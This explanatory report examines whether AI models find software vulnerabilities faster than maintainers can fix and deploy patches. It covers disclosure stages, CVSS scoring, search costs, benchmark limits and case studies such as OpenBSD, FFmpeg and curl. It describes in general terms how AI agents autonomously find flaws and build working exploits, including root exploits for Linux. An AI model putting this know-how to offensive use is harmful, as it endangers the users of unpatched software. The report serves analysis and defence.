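# Will AI find software flaws faster than they can be fixed?

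## What is being predicted, and which terms does it depend on?

Many security researchers, AI companies and officials predict that artificial intelligence will find unknown flaws in widely used software faster than the people responsible for it can fix them. Nearly all large programs contain mistakes, and some let an outsider steal data or take over a machine. For decades a fairly small number of specialists found these mistakes slowly, and the customs for reporting and repairing them developed to suit that pace. US senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds gave a recent version of the prediction in a letter of November 17, 2026 to the Director of National Intelligence. *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems* (Greig and Smalley, 2026) reports that they wrote that AI can discover weaknesses, and help attackers use them, faster than many organizations can respond.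 *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) counts at least 25 names for the expected surge in discovered flaws, and the people who use those names do not all mean the same thing.

### Flaws, exploits and zero-days

A vulnerability (a "flaw" for short) is a weakness in software that an attacker can use to do something the software should not allow. A login page that accepts an empty password has a vulnerability, while a button in the wrong color is only a bug. The maintainer is the person, volunteer group or company responsible for a piece of software and its fixes, such as Mozilla for the Firefox browser.

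An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability, and making one takes more than finding the flaw. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, tested AI models on Firefox's code and graded the two separately. A "proof of concept" had to crash the flawed version but not the repaired one. An exploit had to read a secret from a file that the browser's protections blocked.

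A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maintainers, so no fix exists. The AI company Anthropic used the word in this sense when it announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of them. Google's threat analysts use it more narrowly. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) defines a zero-day as a vulnerability that attackers exploited before a patch was public, and counts 90 for 2025. The two figures measure different things, because Google counted only flaws that attackers were known to have exploited, while Anthropic included any that could have been attacked.

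An N-day is a vulnerability that is publicly known or already fixed, but still open on machines that have not installed the fix. The WannaCry attack of 2017 used one, 59 days after Microsoft published a security bulletin about it.

### One flaw from beginning to end

Suppose two volunteers maintain Pictor, an invented library (ready-made code that other programs build in) for reading image files. In March 2019, a contributor adds support for a new format. The new code reads the picture's size from the file, reserves that much memory, and then copies in all the data the file holds. If the file holds more data than its stated size, Pictor writes past the memory it reserved, and a skilled attacker can craft the extra data so that the computer runs it as commands. A photo app, a website's thumbnail server and a hospital's scan viewer all contain Pictor.

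Nobody notices the flaw for seven years. *On the Threat of npm Vulnerable Dependencies in Node.js Applications* (2020), a study of JavaScript packages, rates the threat at this stage as quite low. An attacker can only search for the flaw, but one who finds it has a zero-day that works against all three products until someone else finds it.

In April 2026 a researcher runs an AI model over Pictor's code and finds the mistake. An attacker with a similar model may find it the same week. When two parties independently find the same flaw, it is called rediscovery. The attacker might be using an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. In that case no company can cut off the attacker's access.

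The researcher reports the flaw on May 4 and can choose how. *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) describes two older customs: settling the matter privately with the vendor, possibly without telling anyone else, and publishing at once, possibly without telling the vendor. The usual practice today is coordinated disclosure, which means reporting a flaw privately to its maintainer and publishing it only after a fix or a deadline. Sometimes an intermediary helps, such as the CERT Coordination Center, which has done this work since 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*. At this stage an attacker could learn of the flaw through a leak, and even an indiscreet remark about "image sizes in Pictor" might be enough. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a writer whose AI agents found a flaw before the public patch, given only a rough idea of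 what it was about.

The next step is triage, which means checking whether a report is real, whether it is a security problem, and how urgent it is. The volunteers open the researcher's sample image, watch Pictor crash and agree that the flaw is serious. They already have eleven other reported flaws to fix, so their backlog of reported but unfixed flaws is now twelve. Anyone who has the zero-day can keep using it until the volunteers fix this flaw.

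On June 1 they repair the code with a few lines that compare the stated size with the real one. This is the upstream fix, a repair made in the original project before the products and machines that use the project have adopted it. Xiao and colleagues explain that an attacker can compare the code before and after a fix and work back from the change to the flaw. Everyone who has not yet received the repair is therefore in more danger after June 1 than before.

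A week later the volunteers publish a notice, and the flaw gets a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. (A real example is CVE-2025-2783, for a flaw in Chrome's protections on Windows.) Attackers can now learn where to look without doing their own research. The fix usually comes before the notice. *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) found this order in about 86% of the cases it traced, but CERT/CC notes that the stages can happen in a different order or repeat within one case.

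Products that use Pictor adopt the fix at different speeds. The photo app ships the repaired version within days. The hospital viewer contains an older version, so somebody has to adapt the fix, and the manufacturer does not release an update until July 20. Until then, the hospital has nothing to install, but an attacker who has compared the versions of Pictor before and after the fix can attack it. Fixes can also be missed when they have to be adapted to older versions. Roi Nisimi, a researcher interviewed in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), looks for "backport gaps", where a project's main code contains a security fix and a released version does not.

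The hospital tests the update, waits for a maintenance night and installs it on September 14. That closes its window of exposure, the time during which attackers can use a flaw on a machine that does not yet have the fix. When the window opened depends on who first found the flaw, and we may never learn who that was. If someone did use the flaw in an attack, it may go on a known-exploited list, which records vulnerabilities seen in real attacks. The US agency CISA and the security firm VulnCheck both keep such lists, and defenders use them to decide what to patch first, according to Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026). The date of a listing is a poor guide to when attacks began. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, point out that CISA entered 287 vulnerabilities on the day it started its list, many of which attackers must have been using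 well before.

### Two gaps inside "patching"

People use "patching" both for writing a fix and for installing it. Different people do the two jobs, and they run into different obstacles. For the hospital the sum looks like this:

report to installation = (report to upstream fix) + (upstream fix to installation) = 28 days + 105 days = 133 days

An AI tool that halved the volunteers' time would have spared the hospital 14 of those days. Part of the second gap was also beyond the hospital's control, because the viewer's manufacturer took seven weeks to pass on the fix.

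Forecasters do not always distinguish the two gaps. In Otto's (2026) *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*, the security veterans Kevin Mandia, Morgan Adamski and Alex Stamos spoke of AI finding bugs faster than anyone can fix them, which most naturally refers to the first gap. In Kitson's (2026) *Anthropic warns of growing cyber threat as AI discovers software vulnerabilities*, Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, described the second gap when he warned that water and electricity operators struggle to apply patches in time. Miller's (2026) *Cyber experts warn AI is overwhelming their response to system flaws* reports that the acting US federal security chief, Michael Duffy, told a conference in August that vulnerabilities "in need of remediation" were piling up higher than ever, which could refer to either gap. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity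 in the Age of Instant Software* distinguishes how quickly AI will write reliable updates from how quickly customers can apply them. Large organizations hesitate to apply updates because an update can break the system it is meant to protect.

Public records are a weak basis for measuring either gap. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy collected 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation. None of the records gave the date the vendor was told, so the researchers could not calculate the time from report to fix. Only 15.7% had a dated fix of any kind. Organizations don't publish the dates on which they install fixes.

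### Four claims that can fail separately

The prediction is really four claims joined together.

Many serious flaws remain in widely used software. An official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Computer Weekly, relies on this claim to predict a "patch wave", arguing that the industry has put off security work for years and that AI will now expose the flaws left behind. If few serious flaws remained, searching the same program again with a better model would turn up little, and independent searchers would keep finding the same flaws. Those results would count against the claim if they appeared across many programs, but would be weak evidence if they came from one carefully maintained program.

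The prediction depends on the claim that AI can find serious, previously unknown flaws cheaply. The cost has to include the false alarms and the hours people spend weeding them out. The claim is doubtful if a confirmed flaw of this kind still costs about what a human specialist would charge, or if the models succeed only when a specialist guides them.

The prediction depends on the claim that fixing cannot speed up as much as finding. Because this claim compares two rates, no number of discoveries can establish it alone. Anthropic, for one, argues that the abilities that make a model good at finding flaws also make it good at repairing them. If confirmed reports multiply while backlogs stay level, maintainers take no longer over each fix, and the fixes work, the claim would be false for the first gap, between finding a flaw and fixing it. It could still be true for the second gap, which depends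 on how soon machines receive a fix that already exists.

The claim that the remaining unfixed flaws cause harm that would not otherwise occur is the hardest of the four to test, because it requires a comparison with a world nobody can observe. An attacker who enters the hospital through Pictor might otherwise have used a stolen password. It would count heavily against the claim if backlogs grew for a long time while the number of victims and the severity of their losses followed their earlier trends. A rise in attacks through newly found flaws would not confirm the claim, since attackers may only have changed their method. A few quiet months are weak evidence either way, because lists of known exploited flaws lag behind the attacks.

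If the first claim is false, the surge in discovered flaws still happens, but it is temporary. If only the fourth is false, maintainers face a lot of work, but the surge does little damage to the public.

### Severity scores, and what a count leaves out

The first claim contains the word "serious". The industry rates how serious a flaw is from 0 to 10, using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Under the current version of CVSS, the US government's vulnerability database, NVD, labels scores of 0.1 to 3.9 low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 to 10 critical. Kitson reported scores of 9.2 for two flaws in the web language PHP that set off emergency repairs in October 2026.

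The score combines how easy a flaw is to attack with how much damage an attack does. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* goes through the calculation for version 3.1, in which each answer to a fixed set of questions has a number. For a flaw whose effects stay within the vulnerable component, the formulas are:

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and each equals 0.56 if the loss is high. The other four variables stand for where the attacker must be, how complicated the attack is, what privileges it needs and whether a victim has to do something. The base score is the sum of the two results, rounded up to one decimal and capped at 10.

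On the thumbnail server, an attacker can send Pictor a bad image over the internet without a login or anyone's help. The values are then 0.85, 0.77, 0.85 and 0.85, and the score is 9.8 (critical). If a victim must first open the image, the last value falls to 0.62 and the score to 8.8 (high). The score doesn't depend on how many machines run Pictor or whether anybody is attacking them. FIRST, the association that maintains CVSS, stresses in its *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) that the base score measures severity and not risk. Version 4.0 also has entries for current threats and the user's own environment, but they are optional.

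A count of flaws is an even worse measure of danger. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's database held 418,263 CVE records in November 2026, and they had evidence of exploitation for 3,690 CVEs, fewer than one in a hundred. Some attacks go unseen, so the true share is higher by an unknown amount, but most of the recorded flaws have probably never harmed anyone.

The answer also depends on what people count. On the public dashboard for its flaw-finding program, Anthropic (2026) uses "candidates" for every distinct crash or suspected flaw its model produces, before anyone checks it. It gives separate totals for flaws reported to maintainers and flaws "patched upstream". Its November update lowered the total for reported flaws, partly because many of the reports were duplicates. A single finding can also have up to three severity ratings, one each from the model, an outside security firm and the maintainer.

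An attack can require several flaws. Charrier and colleagues describe several attacks on phones in 2025 that needed three or more vulnerabilities in sequence, which raised the year's count of flaws even though each flaw did not serve a separate objective. A flaw with a modest severity score can be necessary to such an attack, so repairing it may stop the attack even if two "critical" flaws remain.

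## How do language models find unknown flaws, and at what cost?

The oldest way to find a flaw is to read the code. Someone who read Pictor's source in 2020 might have noticed that nothing compared a picture's stated size with the data that followed. But few people can spot such flaws, and a large program can have millions of lines.

Static analysis tools search code for known patterns of mistakes without running it. As Anthropic notes, this catches common problems such as exposed passwords. But a flaw that depends on how distant parts of a program interact often matches no known pattern, so a person still had to find it.

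Fuzzing means running a program on random input, often millions of times, and watching for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz does this continuously for open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. It favors established projects that many others depend on or that handle data from strangers, according to the admission rules quoted in Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*. When fuzzers were first used on a large scale, people worried that attackers would use them to find flaws faster. Attackers did, according to Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, but fuzzers are now a standard defensive tool.

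Fuzzers, which test programs with random input, seldom trigger flaws that depend on an unusual condition. FFmpeg, a library for playing and converting video, is one of the most heavily fuzzed programs in the world, yet Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in it. FFmpeg numbers the "slices" that make up each frame of a video, and the faulty code fails only if a single frame has 65,536 of them, while real video has a handful. A fuzzer would almost never produce such a frame, but someone reading the code carefully can see that the slice counter can exceed the largest value its table can store. Language models can do this kind of reading, and they can also run the program to check their conclusions.

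### The search, step by step

Anthropic's researchers start by putting the program and its source code in a container, a software environment with no connection to the internet or other machines. The model then rates every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. In Pictor, a file that only lists the names of colors would get a 1, and the file that reads images from strangers a 5.

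The researchers then start many agents, which are copies of the model that can run commands and act on the results. They give each agent a paragraph of instructions that amounts to "find a security vulnerability in this program". They also assign each agent a different file to focus on, starting with the highest-rated files, because otherwise many agents would tend to find the same flaw.

An agent working on Pictor's image reader would read the code and form a hypothesis, perhaps that the program uses the stated size without checking it. To test this, the agent would run Pictor on a sample image. If nothing went wrong, it could use a debugger to look at the program's internal values, then revise the hypothesis and try again. The run would end with a statement that the file has no flaw or with a report that includes a sample input and the steps to reproduce the problem.

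Another agent then judges whether the reported flaw is real and interesting. This removes reports that are technically correct but concern, say, an obscure situation that affects one user in a million. Human specialists check the most severe of the remaining reports before Anthropic sends them to maintainers.

Other companies arrange the work differently. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a search of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) that used "scout" and "analyst" agents to find flaws, with separate stages for validating them and judging whether an attacker could exploit them. The identity-software company Okta ran four search procedures on hundreds of its code repositories. Okta's *Hunting Vulnerabilities Using Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the procedures tended to find different types of flaw, so a program that one has searched thoroughly may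 still contain flaws that another would find.

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had Mythos Preview search for flaws overnight and found a complete, working exploit the next morning. This is good evidence that the model can succeed without a specialist guiding it, although specialists designed the procedure and still check the results.

### Why some finds are almost certain

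Language models sometimes report flaws that do not exist. For memory errors, a large class of flaws, a detector such as AddressSanitizer can determine whether a reported flaw is real without human judgment. Developers build a version of the program with a check before each use of memory and forbidden zones around every block the program reserves. If Pictor tried to write past the end of its block, the check would fail, and the detector would stop the program and print the location of the error.

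Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports about Firefox from its earlier model Opus 4.6, and all of them described real flaws. In the FFmpeg search, Carlini and colleagues had found no false alarms. An alarm from the detector almost always means a real memory error, but it doesn't show that the error is dangerous. Anthropic thinks the 16-year-old FFmpeg flaw, for example, would be hard to turn into a working exploit. The lack of an alarm is only weak evidence that a program has no memory errors, because the detector checks only the code that a particular input runs.

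Flaws in a program's logic have no such detector. A login page that accepts an empty password runs exactly as written, without crashing or touching forbidden memory. It is flawed because its maintainers intended something else. A tool can check for that only if somebody has written down the intended behavior precisely, which nobody has done for most software. So a person usually has to read the report and decide whether the behavior is a flaw.

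Published results make the models look somewhat better than they are. Carlini and colleagues chose mostly memory errors, partly because these are easy to verify. Results are less accurate across Anthropic's wider program, where outside firms and the company's own staff reviewed 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical in severity. According to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*, the reviewers judged 90.6% to be real and confirmed 62.4% as high or critical. The remaining 9.4%, about 165 reports, were false, and each took up a reviewer's time.

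### The price of a search

Anthropic ran its procedure about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for under $20,000 in total. The most serious result was a 27-year-old flaw that lets an outsider crash the machine. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000 and found flaws besides the one in the slice counter.

The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50 by itself. Anyone who quotes that as the price of the flaw is leaving out the other runs, which Anthropic had to pay for because nobody could know in advance which one would succeed. The expected cost is:

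cost per find = cost per run ÷ share of runs that succeed

A thousand runs at an average of $20 each cost $20,000, which is 400 times the $50 cost of the one run that found the flaw. But the same runs also produced several dozen other findings, so attributing the full $20,000 to that flaw overstates its cost. If there were 40 findings in all, each cost about $500 on average, and many were presumably minor.

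OpenAI's Linux search, published in November 2026, gives firmer figures because the company counted flaws at each stage. Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) reports the counts. Dividing the bill of $1.21 million by each of them shows how much the price depends on what one calls a flaw:

| Stage | Flaws | Cost per flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws the system analyzed | 2,308 | about $520 |
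| Flaws it reproduced on a test machine | 1,724 | about $700 |
| Distinct flaws it could use to gain full control from a limited account | 948 | about $1,280 |

The $1,280 per flaw covers all the automated work, including exploits and proposed fixes, so discovery alone cost less. That amount would probably buy only about a day of a security consultant's time. In July, OpenAI had searched the same kernel with an older model and found 166 such flaws for $513,690, or about $3,100 each. The price per flaw fell by nearly 60% in three months, even though maintainers were repairing the kernel during that time.

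None of these sums includes paying the people who check the results. Okta's researchers ran four procedures with two models and accepted that this would mean duplicate findings, more triage and possibly more false alarms. At Anthropic, the human work is now the bottleneck. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that six months of scanning produced more than 29,000 candidate flaws, of which people had been able to review about 6,000.

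Small budgets can work too. Help Net Security's *A $1,400 experiment in AI security auditing outperformed OpenAI’s Codex Security* describes a system that learned from past flaws for a month and has since led to 28 confirmed disclosures. The $1,400 paid only for the month of learning. The later searches cost extra, so each flaw cost more than the $50 these figures suggest.

### What the CyberGym benchmark measures

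The usual evidence that models have improved at this work comes from CyberGym, a test built from 1,507 known flaws in 188 software projects. In the main version, an agent receives a description of one flaw and the unrepaired code. It has to produce an input that crashes this code but not the repaired version. The second condition is meant to ensure that the agent triggered the right flaw. A model's score is the percentage of flaws for which it succeeds.

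In the first run of the test, reported in *CyberGym* (Wang et al., 2026), the best combinations of model and software scored about 20%. Anthropic says the best models scored under 20% at the beginning of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. TechSpot reported scores of 66.6% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 83.1% for its Mythos Preview.

Further gains on CyberGym will be hard to interpret. The research group Epoch AI estimates that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, so the highest practical score is about 95% or lower. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) also points out that the instructions do not make clear that only the described flaw counts. If any crash counted, the best models would already score above 95%. The security company depthfirst traced some failures to the test equipment or to descriptions that did not match the repair. Its *Graduating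 from CyberGym Level 1* concludes that the difference between scores of 90% and 95% may reflect tuning for the test more than skill.

A bigger limitation for anyone interested in unknown flaws is that the agent learns from the description that a flaw exists and roughly what it is, which is a large part of what a searcher has to work out. A high score shows that a model can understand unfamiliar code, connect a written description to the right place in it, and build an input that reaches that place. Discovery requires those skills, but the score doesn't measure how often a model would notice the flaw unprompted or how many false reports it would write along the way.

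A model may also have read about these flaws and their repairs in training, since both were public. Carlini and colleagues saw this in a separate exercise with known Linux flaws, where Mythos Preview sometimes referred to published walkthroughs. Researchers can avoid the problem by testing only on flaws disclosed after the model's training cutoff, as in the $1,400 experiment, or by searching for zero-days, which nobody has found before. CyberGym offers a little evidence from zero-days, since Wang et al. came across 34 of them during their work.

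Harder tests include a setting of *CyberGym* in which the agent must explore without a description of the flaw, and *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), which has 920 tasks in which the agent must find, prove and repair a flaw. Scores can be far lower when the agent cannot see the code. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026) tests models on 100 private websites and web services without source code or hints, and the leading model had solved 22 as of late November. The tasks differ from CyberGym's in several other ways, so the missing code may explain only part of the difference in scores.

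Most tests also reveal little about price. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) object in *Beyond Success Rate* that evaluators commonly measure the best a system can do on a generous computing budget. A model that needs $10 of computing to succeed can get the same score as one that needs $1,000, although someone with a million files to search would decide whether to search at all based on that difference.

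### Why more computing finds more flaws

Suppose that each run has a small chance p of finding a particular flaw. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of n runs finds it is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each run has a 1 in 500 chance of finding a flaw, 100 runs have an 18% chance of finding it and 1,000 runs have an 86% chance. A buyer with enough money can therefore find flaws that the model misses on nearly every run. Runs can also happen in parallel, so a larger budget makes the search faster, whereas adding human experts is much harder. The returns do shrink, because a second 1,000 runs would raise the chance only from 86% to 98%, and no number of runs will find a flaw the model is incapable of recognizing.

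Automatic confirmation makes it practical to run a model many times. If people had to judge every claim, ten times as many runs would mean ten times as many false alarms to read. A memory-error detector allows most of these to be discarded without human review. Logic flaws are harder to confirm automatically, so a larger budget helps less in finding them.

Spending on this scale has already begun, and it makes it harder to judge how much the models have improved. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in model use to Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source developers access to Mythos Preview. At $20 a run, the average for OpenBSD, the full amount would pay for five million runs. Epoch AI suggests that the jump in reported flaws after the program began may be due as much to this spending as to a better model, and that earlier models might have found many of the same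 flaws on the same budget.

Better models also seem to matter. Anthropic gave several models one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points in open-source projects. Opus 4.6 and its smaller relative Sonnet 4.6 each caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest categories, while Mythos Preview caused 595. Each model had the same number of runs, but the cost per run may have differed, and not every crash is a vulnerability. OpenAI's two Linux searches point the same way. The company spent 2.4 times as much in October as in July and found 5.7 times as many exploitable flaws. A stronger model raises p, so buyers find more flaws per dollar and have a reason to spend more.

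## How serious and how new are the flaws AI has found?

A low price per flaw matters only if the flaws are worth finding. Since 2024, AI systems have found some flaws that let a stranger take over a server and others that users will probably never run into. The companies that run the searches, the reviewers they hire and the software's maintainers often disagree about which flaws are serious.

### From one SQLite flaw to twelve in OpenSSL

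In October 2024, Big Sleep, a joint project of Google's security researchers and its AI lab DeepMind, reported a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. Google Project Zero (2024) believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory error in widely used software. The team gave the agent recent changes to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related mistakes. SQLite uses −1 as a special marker in a field that otherwise holds a column's position. One function treated the marker as an ordinary position and wrote data just before the start of a list, overwriting something else in memory. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the day it was reported, before any official release contained it.

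The SQLite flaw was probably exploitable, was unknown to the developers and had only recently entered the code. SQLite's usual fuzzing had missed it, and the team could not find it again with 150 processor-hours of fuzzing. But the team thought a fuzzer built for a specific target would probably do at least as well as the agent. The agent also had recent code changes as a starting point, which someone searching a whole program doesn't have.

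Maintainers saw few finds like this at first. In August 2025, the data-transfer tool curl, which has more than 20 billion installations, got its first accurate report that seemed to come from AI, also from Big Sleep. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, describes the report in daniel.haxx.se's *A new breed of analyzers* (2025) and says nobody outside Google knows how much of the work people did.

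In the same month, AISLE, a start-up that sells automated flaw-finding, began searching OpenSSL, the library that encrypts much of the world's internet traffic. AISLE reported all 12 flaws fixed in OpenSSL's January 27, 2026 release, though one entry also credits a finder from outside the company. AISLE says some of the flaws dated back to 1998, so thousands of researchers had overlooked them.

The severity ratings here come from the maintainers, who give reasons for most of them. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* lists one flaw as high severity, one as moderate and ten as low. In the high-severity flaw, a crafted message overflows a fixed block of memory before OpenSSL has checked the sender, so the attacker needs no key. This may cause a crash or, on some systems, let the attacker run commands. The moderate flaw is a similar overflow, but an attacker can exploit it only if a program opens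 a type of file that people mostly use to store their own private keys, and programs rarely accept such files from strangers. One of the low-severity flaws can only cause a crash, and only in a timestamp service that few people use.

### Hundreds of flaws, then thousands

In February 2026 Anthropic credited Opus 4.6 with finding more than 500 high-severity flaws in open-source software. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues explain that this search also concentrated on memory errors, and that the model removed duplicates and ranked the remaining crashes. People then validated every flaw, at first only Anthropic's own staff and later, as the numbers grew, outside researchers as well. Anthropic labelled all of the flaws "high-severity", and Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) describes them as ranging from ones that could crash a system to ones that could corrupt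 its memory.

One of these flaws was in CGIF, a library for GIF images. CGIF reserved memory on the assumption that compressed data is always smaller than the original, which is nearly always true. But GIF compression builds a dictionary of patterns, and when the dictionary is full, the compressor adds an extra symbol to the output. An image made to exploit this can become larger when compressed and overflow the reserved memory. Tests that ran every line of CGIF could still have missed the flaw, because only a very specific sequence of steps triggers it.

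Maintainers agreed that many of the other flaws Opus 4.6 found were serious. Mozilla rated 14 of the 22 Firefox flaws as high severity, according to *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026).

Mythos Preview followed in April, and Anthropic announced thousands of high- and critical-severity flaws. Outsiders could check very few of them, since maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% and Anthropic was keeping the rest secret. Carlini and colleagues published the details of the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. When one computer sends another a stream of numbered data, the receiver can acknowledge the ranges that have arrived, so the sender repeats only what is missing. OpenBSD has supported this since 1998 and keeps a list of the gaps. It checked that the end of each acknowledged range was plausible, but not the start. An attacker could send a starting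 number so far off that the arithmetic overflowed, and OpenBSD would treat the range as starting both before the gap and after all the data acknowledged so far. It would then delete the only gap on its list, try to attach a new one to the deleted entry, and crash.

Anyone able to connect to such a machine could crash it repeatedly, which could bring down a company's network. Anthropic describes only crashes and does not claim that an attacker could steal data or take control.

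The 16-year-old FFmpeg flaw is milder still, and Anthropic itself judged it not critical. FFmpeg uses the number 65,535 in a table to mark positions that belong to no slice, but a frame with 65,536 slices contains a slice with that number. FFmpeg then treats an empty position as part of that slice and writes a few bytes outside its memory. The choice of marker dates from 2003, but it became a vulnerability only when developers reorganized the code in 2010.

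Other flaws that Mythos Preview found were much worse. It wrote an exploit for the file-sharing server in FreeBSD, another operating system, that gave an outsider with no login full control. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. An attacker could have used it to forge the certificate that proves a website's identity and run a fake bank site that looked genuine to visitors. wolfSSL's maintainers have since fixed it.

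OpenAI's Codex Security also found 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity flaws in a month of scanning in early 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported, though OpenAI rated their severity itself. The evidence for its later GPT-6 Cyber is better because Mozilla, not OpenAI, rated 81 of the new flaws the model found in Firefox as high-severity, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). GPT-6 Cyber also built the working exploits in OpenAI's second Linux search. These are stronger evidence of danger than a rating, even though an attacker needs a limited account first.

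### An old flaw is not necessarily a bad one

News reports often lead with the age of a flaw, as if a 27-year-old flaw must be worse than a recent one. These five cases show no such pattern:

| Flaw | Age when found | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| SQLite, marker read as a position | Not yet released | Probably exploitable |
| OpenSSL, crafted message | About 4 years | High |
| FFmpeg, too many slices | 16 years | Not critical |
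| curl, oldest of a batch of 18 | 25 years | Medium or low |
| OpenBSD, false acknowledgment | 27 years | Crash from outside |

SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that none of the 18 curl flaws was rated above medium. Three of the twelve flaws in the OpenSSL release affect the old version 1.0.2, and all three are rated low. The only flaw rated high does not affect any version before 3.0, which came out in 2021.

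A flaw's age shows that years of review and fuzzing missed it, and that attackers have had a long time to find it. In heavily checked software, the oldest flaws may even be milder, because people find the flaws that many inputs trigger fairly early, and those that remain tend to need unusual conditions. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, makes a similar point about the flaws left in curl. The OpenBSD flaw was an exception, since it worked on any machine that accepted ordinary network connections.

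A flaw can be new without being a new kind of mistake. Stenberg has seen AI tools find many new errors in curl, but none of a new type. The methods AI uses to exploit flaws have been more novel. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system used at least ten previously unknown techniques to exploit the Linux flaws.

Maintainers already knew about some of the flaws AI found. Patrick Garrity, a VulnCheck researcher who follows the ledger where Anthropic records its findings, counted 18 flaws that already had a fix when Anthropic reported them (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* describes an earlier case, in which AISLE had found an OpenSSL flaw and supplied the fix well before Anthropic's report. By November the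 ledger marked more than 1,650 findings as duplicates. That number may include flaws that Anthropic's own models found twice, so it may overstate how many flaws others found first.

Rediscovery also happens with clearly serious flaws. In 2026, the security firm Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* notes that another firm, Wiz, found it independently.

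### How well the severity ratings held up

Thousands of the flaws are still secret, so the counts of serious flaws are based on the model's own severity ratings. To test these ratings, Anthropic had security contractors review 198 of the model's reports. The contractors chose the same severity level as the model in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that, if this agreement held for the remaining findings, the model had found over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more high-severity ones.

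The rate of agreement on severity in the 198 reports did not hold in a larger set. Those reports were not a random sample of the model's findings, because Anthropic sends the highest-rated ones to reviewers first. By May, reviewers had assessed the 1,752 findings mentioned earlier, which the model had rated high or critical, and judged 1,587 to be real. They confirmed only 1,094 of these as high or critical, so they matched the model's exact rating in at most 69% of cases. The model had rated the other 493 too high.

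Maintainers were even stricter than the reviewers. Among the findings in the ledger that both the model and the maintainers had rated, Garrity found that the model rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. These were only the findings whose details Anthropic had revealed by September, and they are not the same set that the reviewers assessed, so the two groups' figures aren't directly comparable. But both groups rated the flaws as less severe than the model did. Garrity suspects that the model was making a generic judgment without expert instructions, and criticizes Anthropic for not publishing the CVSS answers behind the model's ratings, which would show where it and the maintainers disagree.

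The severity of a flaw can also be underestimated. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said GPT-6 Cyber showed that 30 known Firefox problems were more severe than previously reported.

Flaws can also be graded by what a model manages to do with them, which requires no opinion about severity. In the comparison on about 7,000 entry points described earlier, Anthropic graded the worst crash from each run on five tiers, from a basic crash to full control of the program. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes in the two lowest tiers and only a handful in the third and fourth, but it took full control of ten targets. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each reached the third tier once and got no further. The ten targets had all available fixes installed, so the flaws were presumably unknown. Mythos Preview had only one run at each entry point, so it could probably have taken over more than ten.

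A flaw's severity also depends on the attacker's skill. Opus 4.6 found a set of flaws in Firefox's code for running web scripts, but in several hundred attempts it turned them into working exploits only twice. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, a newer model, it succeeded 181 times. A judgment that a flaw would be hard to exploit, such as Anthropic's about FFmpeg, may therefore stop being true as models improve.

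### What curl's maintainers decided

Curl's maintainers have given the most detailed public account of any who have received these reports. In May 2026 they received a report from Mythos Preview listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in about 178,000 lines of code. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026), Stenberg writes that the security team spent several hours on the list and confirmed only one vulnerability, of low severity. Three of the others described behavior that curl's documentation already warns about, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model had been mainly marketing.

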